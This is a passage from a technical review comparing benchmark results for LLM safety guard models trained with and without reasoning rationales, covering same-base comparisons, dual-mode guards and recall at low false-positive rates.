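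Na also tried T5-base, an older 220-million-parameter model that reads the input with one network and writes the output with another. It scored 72.97 with rationales and 80.02 without. Na treats this as supporting evidence only, because the drop may reflect exposure bias. A model trained only on correct text has to continue from its own mistakes when it generates, and these can accumulate when a small model writes a rationale of a few hundred tokens. We can infer little from this result about how rationales affect the larger models that developers normally use as guards.

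### Standard tests at 4B and 8B

Sreedhar and colleagues provide the best evidence at 8B. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on WildGuard's training data for five epochs, once with labels only and once with rationales from DeepSeek-R1. The label-only guard matches the published WildGuard on standard tests. They repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 4B.

| Test | Llama 8B, labels only | Llama 8B, rationales | Change, Llama 8B | Change, Gemma 4B |
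|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest prompts | 88.5 | 88.2 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 84.2 | 83.8 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation prompts | 72.4 | 79.3 | +6.9 | +10.1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests prompts | 100.0 | 99.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| ToxicChat prompts | 71.7 | 72.5 | +0.8 | +5.5 |
| XSTest responses | 87.9 | 93.8 | +5.9 | +0.8 |
| JailbreakBench responses | 86.1 | 85.0 | −1.1 | +4.4 |
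| WildGuardTest responses | 77.1 | 78.5 | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 responses | 81.2 | 77.0 | −4.2 | −0.3 |
| Average | 83.2 | 84.1 | +0.9 | +2.3 |

With Llama, the 0.9-point average gain comes from two tests, OpenAI Moderation and XSTest. On the other seven tests, the rationale guard is 0.7 points worse on average. Its largest loss is 4.2 points, on Aegis 2.0 responses. An operator whose content resembled that test would have done better with the label-only guard.

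It is hard to tell whether the 0.9-point gap is more than noise. Sreedhar and colleagues sampled four sets of outputs from the rationale guard, and its average had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points across them, but that leaves out variation between training runs. The nearest evidence on that variation is a separate experiment in which they trained rationale guards on four random samples of 5,000 examples, and the averages had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If each guard in the main comparison varied that much, the difference between two guards would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and a gap of 0.9 could easily arise by chance. Guards trained on the full dataset probably vary less, but nobody has measured how much less.

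The Gemma gain is larger and depends less on one or two tests. Sreedhar and colleagues also report test-by-test scores for Gemma before any guard training, which hint at what rationales do. On OpenAI Moderation, the untrained model scored 71.3, compared with 65.7 after label-only training and 75.8 after training on rationales. The corresponding ToxicChat scores were 71.8, 67.2 and 72.7. Both tests apply content rules that differ from WildGuard's. Label-only training seems to have fitted the smaller model too closely to WildGuard's definition of harm, and rationales seem to have prevented this.

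### Custom policies

If rationales help a guard apply rules that differ from its training data, the benefit should be greatest on custom policies. Sreedhar and colleagues tested this with two benchmarks. DynaGuardrail has four types of rules, which cover general safety, financial advice, tax advice, and prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the system's instructions. The rules on financial and tax advice ban it. CoSA (Controllable Safety Alignment) has five settings in which the usual rules may not apply. A game studio might allow violent language that a general-purpose assistant would block, and a prosecutor might need graphic descriptions of a crime. Both the label-only guard and the rationale guard receive the relevant policy in the prompt.

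On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, rationales raise the average over the two benchmarks from 84.5 to 87.8.

| Policy | Llama 8B, labels only | Llama 8B, rationales | Change, Llama 8B | Change, Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuardrail: financial advice | 83.6 | 85.5 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| DynaGuardrail: general safety | 90.7 | 88.8 | −1.9 | +3.0 |
| DynaGuardrail: prompt injection | 92.0 | 89.0 | −3.0 | +9.0 |
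| DynaGuardrail: tax advice | 87.5 | 87.1 | −0.4 | −12.9 |
| CoSA: games | 72.0 | 86.5 | +14.5 | +1.1 |
| CoSA: prosecutor | 73.3 | 78.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 |
| CoSA: books | 85.0 | 94.7 | +9.7 | +1.3 |
| CoSA: language | 97.9 | 97.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| CoSA: film | 80.8 | 83.9 | +3.1 | +0.9 |

Nearly all of the Llama gain comes from CoSA, where the average rises from 81.8 to 88.2. On DynaGuardrail, the reported averages are 87.1 for labels only and 87.6 with rationales. Even that half-point gain is doubtful, because the unweighted mean of the four label-only scores is 88.5, not 87.1, while the rationale guard's four scores do average 87.6. By unweighted mean, the label-only guard is ahead by almost a point. Sreedhar and colleagues suggest that DynaGuardrail's rules overlap with the training categories, in which case reasoning would help less.

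The 6.4-point gain on CoSA is well above the variation between repeated generations, where the rationale guard's standard deviation is 2.0 points. But CoSA appears to be a very small benchmark. In the language setting, almost every guard in the study scores exactly 100, 97.3 or 94.4. A guard would get these F1 scores on about 18 harmful items if it made no mistakes, one false alarm, or one false alarm and one miss. If the other settings are of similar size, a single mistake changes a setting's score by around three points, and the 14.5-point gain on games could come from a handful of verdicts. Repeating the generations more times doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every run uses the same few items.

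The Llama result doesn't hold for Gemma, where training with rationales raises scores more on standard tests than on custom policies. Gemma's custom-policy average rises only from 83.1 to 83.4, with a gain of 1.9 points on CoSA and a loss of 1.4 on DynaGuardrail. The loss comes mainly from the ban on tax advice, where the score falls from 87.4 to 74.5. These figures, from Sreedhar and colleagues, contradict their statement that the trends from Llama persist on Gemma, "particularly on custom policy benchmarks".

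### A rationale that comes after the verdict

In the comparisons so far, the guard writes its rationale first, so learning from rationales and writing them could both affect the verdict. In *THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the guard gives its verdict and the categories of harm first, then writes an explanation, called a critique. The critique cannot influence a verdict already given, so any gain must come from training on rationales, which $F_{10} - F_{00}$ measures.

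Wen and colleagues started from Llama Guard 3 8B, already a trained label-only guard, and continued its training on BeaverTails examples. They trained one version on labels alone and another on labels plus critiques by GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The training loss is the sum of a verdict term and a critique term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}.$$

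| Test | Labels only | Labels and critiques | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.7 | 82.3 | −1.4 |
| ToxicChat | 56.0 | 63.5 | +7.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.6 | 75.4 | −0.2 |
| WildGuardMix | 73.8 | 78.7 | +4.9 |
| Average | 72.3 | 75.0 | +2.7 |

The paper reports an average of 74.8 for the guard trained on critiques, slightly below the actual mean of its four scores. Training on critiques made the guard a little worse on BeaverTails, the dataset it was trained on, but better on two of the other three. Training on BeaverTails labels alone raised Llama Guard 3's ToxicChat score from 43.4 to 56.0, and adding critiques raised it further.

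An appendix compares the two orders using 15,000 training examples. The test set appears to be BeaverTails, since the verdict-first guard's scores exactly match its BeaverTails results. For accuracy, an unsafe item counts as correct only if the guard also names the right categories. Macro F1 averages over the categories, so rare kinds of harm count as much as common ones.

| Training on BeaverTails | Accuracy | F1 | Macro F1 |
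|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 79.1 | 83.7 | 75.4 |
| Verdict, then rationale | 81.2 | 82.3 | 76.4 |
| Rationale, then verdict | 78.1 | 81.7 | 69.3 |

The guard that reasons before its verdict scores lowest on all three measures, with a macro F1 6.1 points below that of the label-only guard. With 9,000 training examples, this rationale-first guard has a higher F1 than the other rationale guard, 71.0 to 69.9, but lower accuracy and macro F1. The comparison also covers only BeaverTails, the one test on which critiques lowered F1 in the main results, so it does not show whether a rationale-first guard would have matched the gains on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix.

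### Why the results disagree

Weak label-only baselines explain the largest differences. When the label-only guard performs about as well as other label-only guards with similar training, rationales add between zero and about two points on standard tests. GuardReasoner's ablation shows much larger gains, but it compares against label-only guards that lose up to 31 points on a task when trained on more data.

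Read more favorably, that ablation suggests that training on rationales may be less sensitive to inconsistent or incomplete labels, since it produced good guards at every size from the same mixture on which label-only training failed. That would help a developer who has to combine datasets with different annotation rules. But the benefit would come from training that works despite flawed labels, and Na's results suggest that a developer can get the same accuracy at 1B by giving the label-only guard complete labels and a better training setup.

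Size is a weaker explanation. Liu and colleagues report gains over label-only guards trained on the mixture that grow with model size, but their gains over label-only guards trained on WildGuardTrain are 6.7, 8.3 and 4.5 points, with no clear trend. Sreedhar and colleagues find a larger gain on standard tests at 4B than at 8B, although the two models come from different families. Larger models might still write better rationales and benefit more from them. Testing this would require repeating Na's experiment at several sizes within one model family, with a sound label-only guard at each size.

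The average gain from rationales also depends on which tasks it includes. Refusal makes up a third of the average that both Liu and colleagues and Na use, and it is the task where the faulty baseline distorted the comparison most. Compared with label-only guards trained on WildGuardTrain, rationale guards are 2.0 points worse on refusal at 1B and 1.7 worse at 3B, but 2.0 better at 8B. On prompt harm, the rationale guards score 6 to 22 points higher, but they had also trained on ToxicChat, the largest of the prompt tests.

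Good guards may also score similarly on the standard tests because some of the labels are disputable. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to relabel the items that GuardReasoner 8B had got wrong. With the majority's labels, its average score rose from 84.09 to 90.98. Relabeling only a guard's errors can't lower its score, so 90.98 isn't a fair estimate of its accuracy. But the increase does suggest that many of the remaining errors at this level are disputes about the label. Neither rationales nor a better label-only training recipe can reliably raise the score on such items.

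Whether the content rules are familiar to the model explains more of the remaining variation. Rationales made no difference in Na's evaluation, where most of the prompts come from collections that also supplied training data. In the NVIDIA experiments, rationales slightly lowered scores on WildGuardTest prompts, which match the training data, but raised them by 7 to 10 points on OpenAI Moderation, which doesn't. The CoSA result on Llama fits this pattern, as do ThinkGuard's gains outside BeaverTails. But there are substantial exceptions. Gemma gained almost nothing on custom policies overall, DynaGuardrail shows no reliable benefit on either model, and ThinkGuard didn't improve on OpenAI Moderation.

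Even when rationales help with unfamiliar rules, the guard model may not need to write them before giving its verdict, because ThinkGuard's gains came from training alone.

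## What rationales add to the training data

In a same-base comparison, both guards train on the same examples but with different supervision. The label-only guard learns from a few yes-or-no answers per example. The reasoning guard usually also learns from an explanation written by a much larger model that had seen the correct answers. The reasoning guard may score higher because it learned to reason, because it picked up some of the larger model's knowledge about harmful content, or because it had more text to learn from.

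### The teacher's account of the label

In the tiger exchange, the label "harmful" doesn't show whether the problem with the reply is the exotic animal, the zoo or the theft, so a guard trained only on labels has to infer this from other examples. A rationale that mentions encouraging theft identifies the problem directly. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, a paper about training assistants to refuse harmful requests, similarly argues that training on bare refusals is under-specified and that this leads to poor results on unfamiliar attacks.

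In the NVIDIA experiments, Sreedhar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the content categories as well as the labels. They prompted it to use the categories to determine why the content was harmful, with the same wording even when the labels were "unharmful". The label-only guard also had the categories in its prompt, but its training targets never included the one that applied. Part of the rationales' benefit could therefore come from the category annotation, which a label-only guard could learn to output as a single word. This can't fully explain ThinkGuard's gains, because its label-only baseline already output categories.

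When the teacher is shown the labels, the guard learns its verdicts from the datasets and only the explanations from the teacher, so it can outperform the teacher. The 8B guard that Liu and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's rationales averages 83.3 F1, while GPT-4o averages only 78.6 when it reasons step by step without the labels. GPT-4o's score is lower partly because it declined some requests.

If a label is wrong, a teacher told to justify it will probably write a plausible defense of the mistake. Na argues that a guard trained on such rationales inherits the errors rather than correcting them. When Na randomly corrupted 10%, 20% and 30% of the training labels for the label-only encoder, its score fell from 83.0 to 82.2, 81.5 and 80.6. Na didn't train a reasoning guard on corrupted labels with matching rationales, so we can't tell from this experiment which kind of guard bad labels hurt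 more.

### The verdict's share of the loss

Rationales also make the training targets much longer. Liu and colleagues report an average of 3.61 steps per example and a mean length of 133.97 per step, but give no unit for the length. Multiplying the two gives about 484 per rationale. This makes the training rationales twice as long as those the finished 8B guard writes if the unit is tokens, or half as long if it is characters, assuming four characters per token. The verdict length in the table, 17 tokens, is an assumption based on the length of the label-only guard's output.

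| Assumption about the training rationales | Tokens per rationale | Verdict's share of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 134 tokens per step | 484 | 3% |
| Same length as the guard's own rationales | 243 | 7% |
| 134 characters per step | about 121 | 12% |

On any of these assumptions, rationales multiply the number of target tokens by at least eight, so the verdict makes up at most an eighth of them. The three labels alone make up even less, since most of the verdict's 17 tokens are probably fixed wording.

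Training a guard to predict an explanation may stop it from memorizing labels, because it must represent what the exchange is about. It could also hurt, because only a small part of each update then improves the verdict directly. The length of the rationales is unlikely to matter much by itself, since Sreedhar and colleagues got the same average score on standard tests when they cut the rationales to a single sentence.

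### Whether reasoning guards need fewer examples

If a model learns more from a rationale than from a label alone, a reasoning guard should need fewer examples. Liu and colleagues report prompt-harm scores for four training set sizes, all with rationales, and conclude that more data helps. At 8B, F1 rises from 77.83 with 100,358 examples to 80.35 with 127,544. However, each of the three smaller sizes exactly matches the size of the full corpus with one of its four collections removed.

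| Collection left out | Examples left | 1B | 3B | 8B | Loss at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (27,186) | 100,358 | 76.09 | 77.70 | 77.83 | 2.52 |
| Aegis (10,798) | 116,746 | 78.51 | 79.16 | 80.21 | 0.14 |
| ToxicChat (2,801) | 124,743 | 78.22 | 79.48 | 80.13 | 0.22 |
| None | 127,544 | 78.57 | 80.00 | 80.35 | – |

The experiment therefore measures what each collection contributes, not the effect of the amount of data. At 8B, leaving out ToxicChat lowers performance slightly more than leaving out Aegis, which is almost four times as large, though differences this small could be noise.

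In the ToxicChat row, removing the ToxicChat training data lowers the prompt-harm score by only 0.2 points, even though the ToxicChat test has the most weight in that score. Unless other tests improved enough to hide a larger drop, those examples explain little of GuardReasoner's eight-point lead over WildGuard on the ToxicChat test.

Sreedhar and colleagues varied the amount of training data more cleanly by taking random subsets of the same dataset. Their reasoning guard averages 84.2 on standard tests when trained on 5,000 WildGuard examples and 84.1 when trained on the full set. With a second dataset, Aegis 2.0, it averages 84.1 with 5,000 examples and 84.6 with the full set. A guard trained on only 500 WildGuard examples scores 82.8, but its training used 50 passes over the data instead of the usual five. An appendix gives results for 500 examples with the usual number of passes, averaged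 over four random subsets.

| Distinct examples | Passes | Examples seen in training | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | – | 0 | 77.4 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 74.6 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 78.0 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 12,500 | 82.8 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 25,000 | 84.0 |
| 500 | 50 | 25,000 | 82.8 |
| Full set (about 87,000) | 5 | about 434,000 | 84.1 |

A guard trained for five passes over 500 examples scores almost three points below the model it started from. Training for fifty passes instead raises its score by 8.2 points. Replacing the 500 examples with 5,000 different ones, while keeping the total amount of training the same, adds only 1.2 points. Much of the apparent effect of data quantity below 5,000 examples is therefore an effect of training time.

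Sreedhar and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning guards need far fewer examples than "their non-reasoning counterparts". Testing this requires label-only guards trained from the same base on the same subsets, but the preprint includes none in its main text or appendices. The only label-only guard they trained from this base used the full dataset and scored 83.2. A reasoning guard trained on 5,000 examples matches that score, but a label-only guard might also level off at 5,000. The untrained model scores 77.4, so the label-only guard gained only about six points from the whole dataset. The missing runs would take little compute, since each of the paper's fine-tuning experiments took between one and four hours on eight GPUs.

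Na makes the opposite comparison. A label-only encoder trained on a quarter of GuardReasoner's corpus, about 32,000 examples, scores 81.43, within about 0.6 points of the published GuardReasoner 1B, which was trained on the full corpus. Na presents this as evidence that label-only guards are data-efficient. Both papers compare the kind of guard they favor, trained on reduced data, with the other kind trained on full data. Both results could therefore hold simply because scoring well on the benchmarks doesn't require much training data.

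The encoder's curve can't replace the missing one. The encoder's score rises 1.5 points, to 82.90, when its training data grows from a quarter of the corpus to all of it, while NVIDIA's reasoning guard gains nothing beyond 5,000 examples. But the encoder's classification layers start with no training on the task, whereas Llama 3.1 8B Instruct can already moderate content fairly well. The two studies also use different tests.

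Even if reasoning guards need fewer labeled examples, they don't necessarily need less supervision. NVIDIA's full-length rationales average about 300 tokens, so 5,000 of them contain about 1.5 million tokens of DeepSeek-R1's text, while the full dataset contains at most about 260,000 yes-or-no labels. A developer who trains on 5,000 examples saves on human annotation but has to pay for the teacher model and for filtering its output.

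The kind of data can matter more than the amount. Sreedhar and colleagues added rationales for 1,080 dialogues about staying on topic, in which the system's instructions say which subjects are allowed. This raised the custom-policy average from 87.1 to 89.3, while going from 5,000 examples to the full safety dataset raised it only to 87.8. Most of the gain came from the small CoSA benchmark. In another experiment, they ran a second round of training that gave extra weight to examples a trained guard had classified correctly in only two or three of four attempts. The average on standard tests rose from 84.1 to 84.8, almost as large a gain as the 0.9 points that separate their rationale and label-only guards. They didn't train a label-only guard with the added dialogues or the reweighted examples.

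### Separating the teacher's knowledge from reasoning

One way to pass on a teacher's knowledge without any reasoning is to train on its soft labels, which are probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. If the teacher gives verdict $y$ the probability $q(y \mid X, S)$, the guard minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_y q(y \mid X, S)\,\log P_\theta(y \mid I, X, S).$$

The teacher might give a borderline request a probability of 0.6 and a blatant one 0.99, so a guard trained on these probabilities learns how clear each case is. The teacher must not be given the correct label, or its probabilities would all be close to 0 or 1. If this guard matched one trained on the same teacher's rationales, the teacher's judgment would be enough to explain the gain. None of the same-base comparisons includes a guard trained on teacher probabilities. Na tried label smoothing, which softens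 every label by the same amount and involves no teacher, but the encoder scored about the same with it (82.88) as without it (82.90). Any benefit from a teacher's soft labels would therefore have to come from how the labels differ between examples.

Shuffled rationales would test whether rationales help regardless of their content. Each example would get a rationale written for another example with the same labels, which preserves the length, the style and the agreement with the verdict but breaks the link to the exchange. If the gain remained, neither reasoning nor knowledge about the case could explain it. Shuffling the sentences within each rationale would be a more specific test, because it keeps the teacher's observations and changes only the order of the argument. In both tests, it would be best to put the shuffled text after the verdict, where ThinkGuard puts its rationales, so that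 the guard doesn't have to base its answer on nonsense. The published guard comparisons include neither test.

Sreedhar and colleagues' NVIDIA results include an accidental control for general reasoning ability, a Llama 8B model that DeepSeek trained on R1's general reasoning, with no guard training. It averages 68.4 on standard safety tests, nine points below the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the custom policies of DynaGuardrail it scores 84.9, ten points above the ordinary model, but on CoSA the two tie at 82.2. The guard trained on R1's moderation rationales reaches 88.2 on CoSA. General reasoning practice doesn't seem to be enough to produce that gain, so the moderation content of the rationales may play a larger role. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two models without guard training also differ in their earlier instruction training.

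RSafe, the guard trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher, learns from rationales it writes itself. It averaged 81.8 F1 on the six benchmarks Zheng and colleagues used, close to the 82.1 of GuardReasoner 8B, which trained on GPT-4o's rationales and over ten times as many examples. A guard can therefore reach this level without a teacher's explanations. But the two guards have different base models, and unlike GuardReasoner, RSafe also trained on examples from SafeRLHF, one of the six benchmarks. RSafe is efficient only in its use of labels, since it wrote about 120,000 rationales during training, with four samples per example and three passes.

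Sreedhar and colleagues got the opposite result when they tried the same kind of reinforcement learning. All their reward-trained guards did worse than those fine-tuned on R1's rationales, despite a search over learning rates, sampling temperatures and numbers of samples. The reward-trained guards tended to miss more harmful content. The best one started from a guard already fine-tuned on 5,000 of R1's rationales, and the further training lowered that guard's average score by 1.1 points. This could mean that R1 supplies something the guard can't learn on its own, or only that the reinforcement learning was hard to tune.

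*ProGuard* (Yu, Li et al., 2025) compares two versions of a guard that screens text and images, both trained with the same reinforcement learning. One version first trained on 2,000 rationales from GPT-4o, while the other went straight to reinforcement learning. The main visible effect of the rationales was longer reasoning, averaging 114 tokens compared with 52 without them. Neither version was consistently better across five evaluation tasks. However, 2,000 rationales is a small number compared with the 87,000 examples in the main dataset, and the comparison has no label-only guard.

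A cleaner control would keep ordinary fine-tuning and change only which model writes the rationales. The base model would be given each example with its correct label and write the rationale, and a fresh copy of the same model would then train on the examples with these rationales. That would remove the larger model's knowledge while keeping the labels, the format and the approximate length. Sreedhar and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one teacher, and neither they nor Liu and colleagues tried using the base model as the teacher.

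Rewarding correct verdicts also doesn't ensure that the rationale contributed to them, since a guard earns the same reward if it would have been right without the rationale. *AdaGuard* (2026) addresses this by training a guard that can choose whether to reason, with an extra reward term for the value of reasoning. The guard reasoned on only some inputs when trained with that term, but came to reason on almost every input when trained without it.

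## Reasoning switched on and off in the same trained model

Some guards can answer with or without a rationale. Both modes use the same weights, so comparing them gives $F_{11} - F_{10}$, the value of writing a rationale when the guard has already learned from rationales.

### NVIDIA's dual-mode guard

Sreedhar and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in both formats, using rationales for a random half of WildGuard's examples and bare labels for the rest. On the nine standard tests, this dual-mode guard averages 84.7 without a rationale and 84.6 with one. The guard they trained from the same base on labels alone averages 83.2. If these three scores stand for $F_{10}$, $F_{11}$ and $F_{00}$, the total gain splits as follows:

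$$\underbrace{84.6 - 83.2}_{\text{total: } +1.4} = \underbrace{(84.7 - 83.2)}_{\text{training: } +1.5} + \underbrace{(84.6 - 84.7)}_{\text{writing: } -0.1}$$

All of the gain on standard tests comes from training. On custom policies, the label-only guard scores 84.5, and the dual-mode guard scores 85.5 without a rationale and 86.8 with one. Of that 2.3-point gain, 1.0 comes from training and 1.3 from writing the rationale.

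The next table applies the same split to both base models and to the two custom-policy benchmarks separately.

| Base model and tests | Label-only guard | Dual-mode, rationale off | Dual-mode, rationale on | Gain from training | Gain from writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, standard | 83.2 | 84.7 | 84.6 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| Llama 8B, DynaGuardrail | 87.1 | 87.7 | 87.0 | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| Llama 8B, CoSA | 81.8 | 83.2 | 86.5 | +1.4 | +3.3 |
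| Gemma 4B, standard | 80.7 | 81.6 | 83.0 | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| Gemma 4B, DynaGuardrail | 84.4 | 86.5 | 82.9 | +2.1 | −3.6 |
| Gemma 4B, CoSA | 81.8 | 79.7 | 84.2 | −2.1 | +4.5 |

On both base models, writing a rationale raises the score on CoSA and lowers it on DynaGuardrail. Sreedhar and colleagues recommend leaving the rationale off while the content rules stay the same and turning it on for new ones. Of the two benchmarks, only the CoSA results support this advice. With Llama, turning the rationale on lowers the score for all four types of DynaGuardrail rule, by 1.4 to 2.1 points.

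The CoSA gains also depend on only a few verdicts. If CoSA's five settings have as few items as their scores suggest, one verdict changes the CoSA average by about 0.6 points, so Llama's 3.3-point gain amounts to roughly six verdicts. Gemma's gain makes the effect more believable, although both guards were tested on the same few items.

Scores on individual tests help explain some of the gains and losses in the earlier same-base comparisons.

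| Test | Label-only guard | Dual-mode, off | Dual-mode, on | Guard trained only on rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, OpenAI Moderation | 72.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| Llama 8B, XSTest responses | 87.9 | 92.5 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| Llama 8B, Aegis 2.0 responses | 81.2 | 81.2 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 4B, OpenAI Moderation | 65.7 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 4B, ban on tax advice | 87.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 | 74.5 |

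The Llama guard keeps its full gain on OpenAI Moderation when it writes no rationale, so the gain comes from training. The losses on Aegis 2.0 responses and on the tax-advice ban appear only when the guard writes a rationale. In the tax case, writing a rationale may lead the guard to disregard a rule that forbids harmless-looking content, but the published scores can't show whether that happened. On the eight standard tests other than Aegis 2.0 responses, writing a rationale improves the Llama guard's score by about half a point on average.

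The estimate for writing is more reliable than the estimate for training. Both modes use the same weights, so variation between training runs can't cause a difference between them, although another run might give a somewhat different result. The training estimate compares two guards, each trained once. By the rough estimate used earlier, chance differences between two such guards have a standard deviation of up to 0.7 points, so a 1.5-point gain is suggestive but not conclusive.

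Only half of the dual-mode guard's training examples were also in the label-only format. The label-only guard trained on all of the examples in that format and may have fitted WildGuard's definition of harm too closely. Some of the apparent benefit of learning from rationales could therefore come from less label-only training. Training a label-only guard on a random half of the data would test this, but Sreedhar and colleagues didn't do so.

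Other developers offer both modes. *DynaGuard* (2025) presents guards for user-defined rules, built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Its 8B guard averages 79.7 with a rationale and 78.4 without one across safety benchmarks and a test of unseen rules, close to NVIDIA's result on custom policies. IBM describes thinking and non-thinking modes in its latest Granite Guardian, and the guard in *AprielGuard* (2025) also has a reasoning mode. Evaluators can use guards like these to measure the effect of writing a rationale without training a model.

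### Accuracy and recall in Apple's experiments

Chegini and colleagues at Apple tested nine models with and without reasoning on nine of the safety tests in GuardReasoner's suite, measuring accuracy and recall at a 1% false positive rate.

Five of the nine models (two sizes of Llama 3 and three of Qwen2.5) are general-purpose and reason when prompted to. QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32B Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning all reason by default. The ninth is a guard that the researchers made by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on GuardReasoner's training data.

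They opened the verdict field themselves so that every model had to give a verdict on every item. To measure accuracy, they counted an item as flagged if the model gave "Unsafe" a higher probability than "Safe".

| Model | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Recall at 1% false positives, off | Recall at 1% false positives, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 54.5 | 65.8 | 21.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 77.7 | 31.8 | 29.5 |
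| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6 | 78.9 | 33.5 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4 | 81.9 | 32.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5 | 81.8 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| K2-Think | 81.7 | 82.4 | 39.8 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 81.9 | 80.2 | 39.9 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned as a guard | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 |

Reasoning raises accuracy for seven of the nine models, but the median change is only 0.7 points. It lowers recall at a 1% false positive rate for all nine, with a median loss of 17.6 points. The fine-tuned guard has the largest loss, catching 40.0% of harmful items without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

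The size of QwQ-32B's drop in recall depends on the prompt. When the prompt also asks for a confidence rating, recall falls from 30.6 without reasoning to 16.8 with it. The drop is larger with the plain prompt, as the table shows.

Even the small accuracy gains may overstate what reasoning adds, because accuracy depends on the threshold as well as on how well the model separates harmful from harmless items. AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On these safety tests, seven of the nine models have a lower AUROC with reasoning than without it.

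On ToxicChat, where most messages are harmless, reasoning raises Llama 3 1B's accuracy from 44.7% to 75.2% but lowers its AUROC from 0.913 to 0.834. Without reasoning, the model ranks messages better but flags far too many. The fine-tuned guard has a similar problem on OpenAI Moderation, where reasoning raises accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4% but lowers AUROC from 0.950 to 0.921. In both cases, an operator with some labeled examples could probably move the threshold to recover much of the accuracy lost when reasoning is off, without using more compute per verdict.

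The fine-tuned guard's disadvantage with reasoning shrinks as the limit on false positives loosens.

| Limit on false positives | Recall, reasoning off | Recall, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.8 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 40.0 | 13.8 |
| 3% | 54.8 | 32.2 |
| 5% | 62.6 | 46.0 |

At its default threshold, the reasoning mode catches 76.9% of harmful items but also flags 15.3% of harmless ones. An operator who can tolerate that many false alarms may find this recall acceptable.

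### How polarized scores lower recall

Chegini and colleagues trace the loss of recall to the guard's confidence. With reasoning on, most of the fine-tuned guard's scores lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for items it gets wrong. Without reasoning, more scores fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong verdicts tend to be less confident. For harmless items that the guard ends up flagging, the probability of "Unsafe" rises as it writes its rationale.

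In the earlier invented example, a guard screens 100 harmful and 900 harmless messages and flags 80 of the harmful ones and 40 of the harmless ones. A 1% limit on false alarms allows nine out of 900, so the operator must raise the threshold until the guard no longer flags 31 of the 40 harmless messages.

Suppose the guard reasons and gives all 120 flagged messages scores near 1, in no useful order. A threshold that keeps 9 of the 40 mistakes will then keep about the same share of the correct flags, or 18 of the 80, so recall falls from 80% to 18%.

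Now suppose the guard doesn't reason and flags the same 120 messages, but 31 of its false alarms and only 25 of its correct flags score below 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.7 leaves nine false alarms and 55 harmful messages caught, for a recall of 55%. At the default threshold, the guard has the same accuracy and F1 with and without reasoning.

This loss occurs because confident mistakes rank among the correct flags or above them. Extreme scores alone wouldn't cause it, since only the order of the scores matters. A likely reason for this ranking is that the final probability reflects how well the verdict fits the rationale more than how clear the original case was.

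Reasoning can still help under a strict limit on false positives if the model raises few false alarms at its default threshold. Chegini and colleagues also tested hallucination detection, in which a model checks whether a document supports an answer. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flags only 2.4% of the supported answers at its default threshold. Its recall at 1% false positives is 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaged over the six hallucination tests, however, its recall is lower with reasoning (39.2%) than without (51.8%).

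One of the three ways the researchers tried to repair the scores was to prompt QwQ-32B for a confidence score from 0 to 100 and use that instead. This gave a recall of 15.5 with reasoning and 10.0 without, both lower than the recall from token probabilities under the same prompt. On several tests, recall fell to zero. Stated confidence takes only a limited set of values, so many items tie and the operator can't set a precise threshold.

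Another approach was to tell the model to answer "Unsafe" only if it was certain to at least a set percentage. On ToxicChat, requiring 90% certainty raised recall with reasoning from 21.5 to 40.1 for QwQ-32B and from 35.9 to 55.0 for K2-Think. The models still did better overall without reasoning.

The most successful repair was an ensemble that averages the scores from the two modes with equal weight. If the reasoning score is close to 0 or 1, the score without reasoning decides the order within each group. On CovidQA, the ensemble's recall was 79.2, higher than either mode alone. Chegini and colleagues conclude that it combines the strengths of both modes, but their safety results are less impressive:

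| Model | Accuracy: off | Accuracy: on | Accuracy: ensemble | Recall at 1%: off | Recall at 1%: on | Recall at 1%: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 54.5 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 21.7 | 3.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 31.8 | 29.5 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6 | 78.9 | 79.2 | 33.5 | 21.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 32.6 | 30.4 | 33.9 |
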